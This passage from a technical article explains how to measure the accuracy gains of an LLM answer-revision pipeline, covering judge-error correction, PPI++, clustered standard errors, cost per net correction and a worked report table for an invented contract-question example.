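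This correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same before and after revision. Suppose the revised answers sound more convincing, so the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers instead of 30%. It would accept 72.0% of the final answers. Correcting with the old rate would give an estimated accuracy of 70.0% and a gain of 10 points, more than twice the true gain.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting for judge errors with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model removed most of that error but left an interval too wide to be useful. Comparing first and revised answers carries the same risk, so people need to label samples of both.

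Human labels are often more useful for measuring accuracy directly than for correcting a judge's scores. Suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate the judge's error rates, and the judge scores all 500 answers. The corrected accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers and measuring accuracy without the judge gives a margin of about 7 points.

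In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that this is typical. They tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Even under ideal conditions, the corrected judge needed fewer human labels than direct scoring in only six pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers but would have needed four times as many labels as direct scoring.

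A developer can make better use of the judge by adjusting the accuracy measured on a human-labelled random sample. The developer subtracts the judge's acceptance rate on the sample from its rate on all the answers, then adds a fraction of the difference to the sample accuracy. A method called PPI++ chooses the fraction that gives the smallest error. With this judge and many more judged answers than labelled ones, PPI++ would reduce the 7-point margin to about 5 points. It was the most reliable correction in Fiedler's tests, although it still overestimated the biology difference.

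Even a 5-point margin of error is too wide to measure a 4-point gain. But the gain depends only on the answers that the pipeline changed. In this example, the pipeline keeps the 250 answers that pass the first check, so human graders can find every answer that revision corrected or made wrong by reading the other 250 and their revisions. The graders should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which is the revision.

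### Repeated runs and related questions

Models often give different answers when run again on the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging several runs of each question and treating the average as one observation. In his example, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so beyond a few runs, new questions help more. He also advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured.

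Related questions can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose each question appears in five paraphrases, and the pipeline gets the same result on all five. Ten fixes and three breaks are then counted as 50 and 15, and z rises from 1.94 to 4.34, even though the paraphrases add no new information.

The solution is to group related questions into clusters, such as all questions about one contract. Let D be the change in a question's score after revision: 1 for a fix, −1 for a break, 0 for no change, or an average over several runs. To get the clustered standard error of the gain, add up D minus the overall average gain within each cluster, square each cluster's total, sum the squares, take the square root, and divide by the total number of questions. On one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026), a Python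 library, does such calculations for comparisons on the same questions.

The developer can test the analysis by comparing two groups that have no real difference. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, repeatedly split one agent's users at random into two halves. When they treated every exchange as independent, they found at least one difference in 98% of the splits. After they grouped exchanges by user and adjusted the thresholds, the rate fell to 4.5%.

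### Cost per net correction

The number of extra calls per net correction is the number of calls the loop adds, divided by fixes minus breaks. The invented pipeline makes 1,000 more calls than a single answer does and gains 20 right answers, so it uses 50 extra calls per net correction. The confidence interval for the gain puts this figure between 28 and about 230 calls. If breaks equal or outnumber fixes, the figure doesn't exist, and evaluators should state that in the report.

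A method that uses fewer tokens can also be more accurate. With test feedback, Verma's smallest model used 129,000 output tokens and solved 46 more tasks than with a single program. With fresh attempts, it used 63,000 tokens and solved 69 more than with a single program.

### A completed report

The table gives the results for the contract pipeline. The loop beats a single answer, but there is no evidence that it beats a vote among three answers, which uses the same number of calls. The voting comparison assumes that only the loop was right on 38 questions and only the vote was right on 44.

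| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Test set | 500 questions, one per contract; one run |
| External measure | Lawyers' reference answers, hidden from the pipeline |
| Internal pass rate | 50.0% before revision, 89.0% after |
| Accuracy, all questions | 60.0% before revision, 64.0% after |
| Gain, with 95% interval | 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.1); mid-p = 0.01 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 42 of 200 (21.0%) |
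| Right answers broken | 22 of 300 (7.3%) |
| False passes | 60 of 200 wrong answers before revision, 145 of 180 after |
| False alarms | 110 of 300 right answers before revision, 20 of 320 after |
| If rejected answers are withheld | 89.0% coverage; 67.4% of returned answers right |
| Every answer revised | 58.8% accuracy |
| Random verdict | 59.4% accuracy |
| Oracle check | 72.0% accuracy |
| Majority vote, same number of calls | 65.2% accuracy |
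| Pipeline minus majority vote | −1.2 points (−4.7 to 2.3) |
| Calls per question | 3 |
| Extra calls per net correction | 50 for the pipeline, 38 for the vote |
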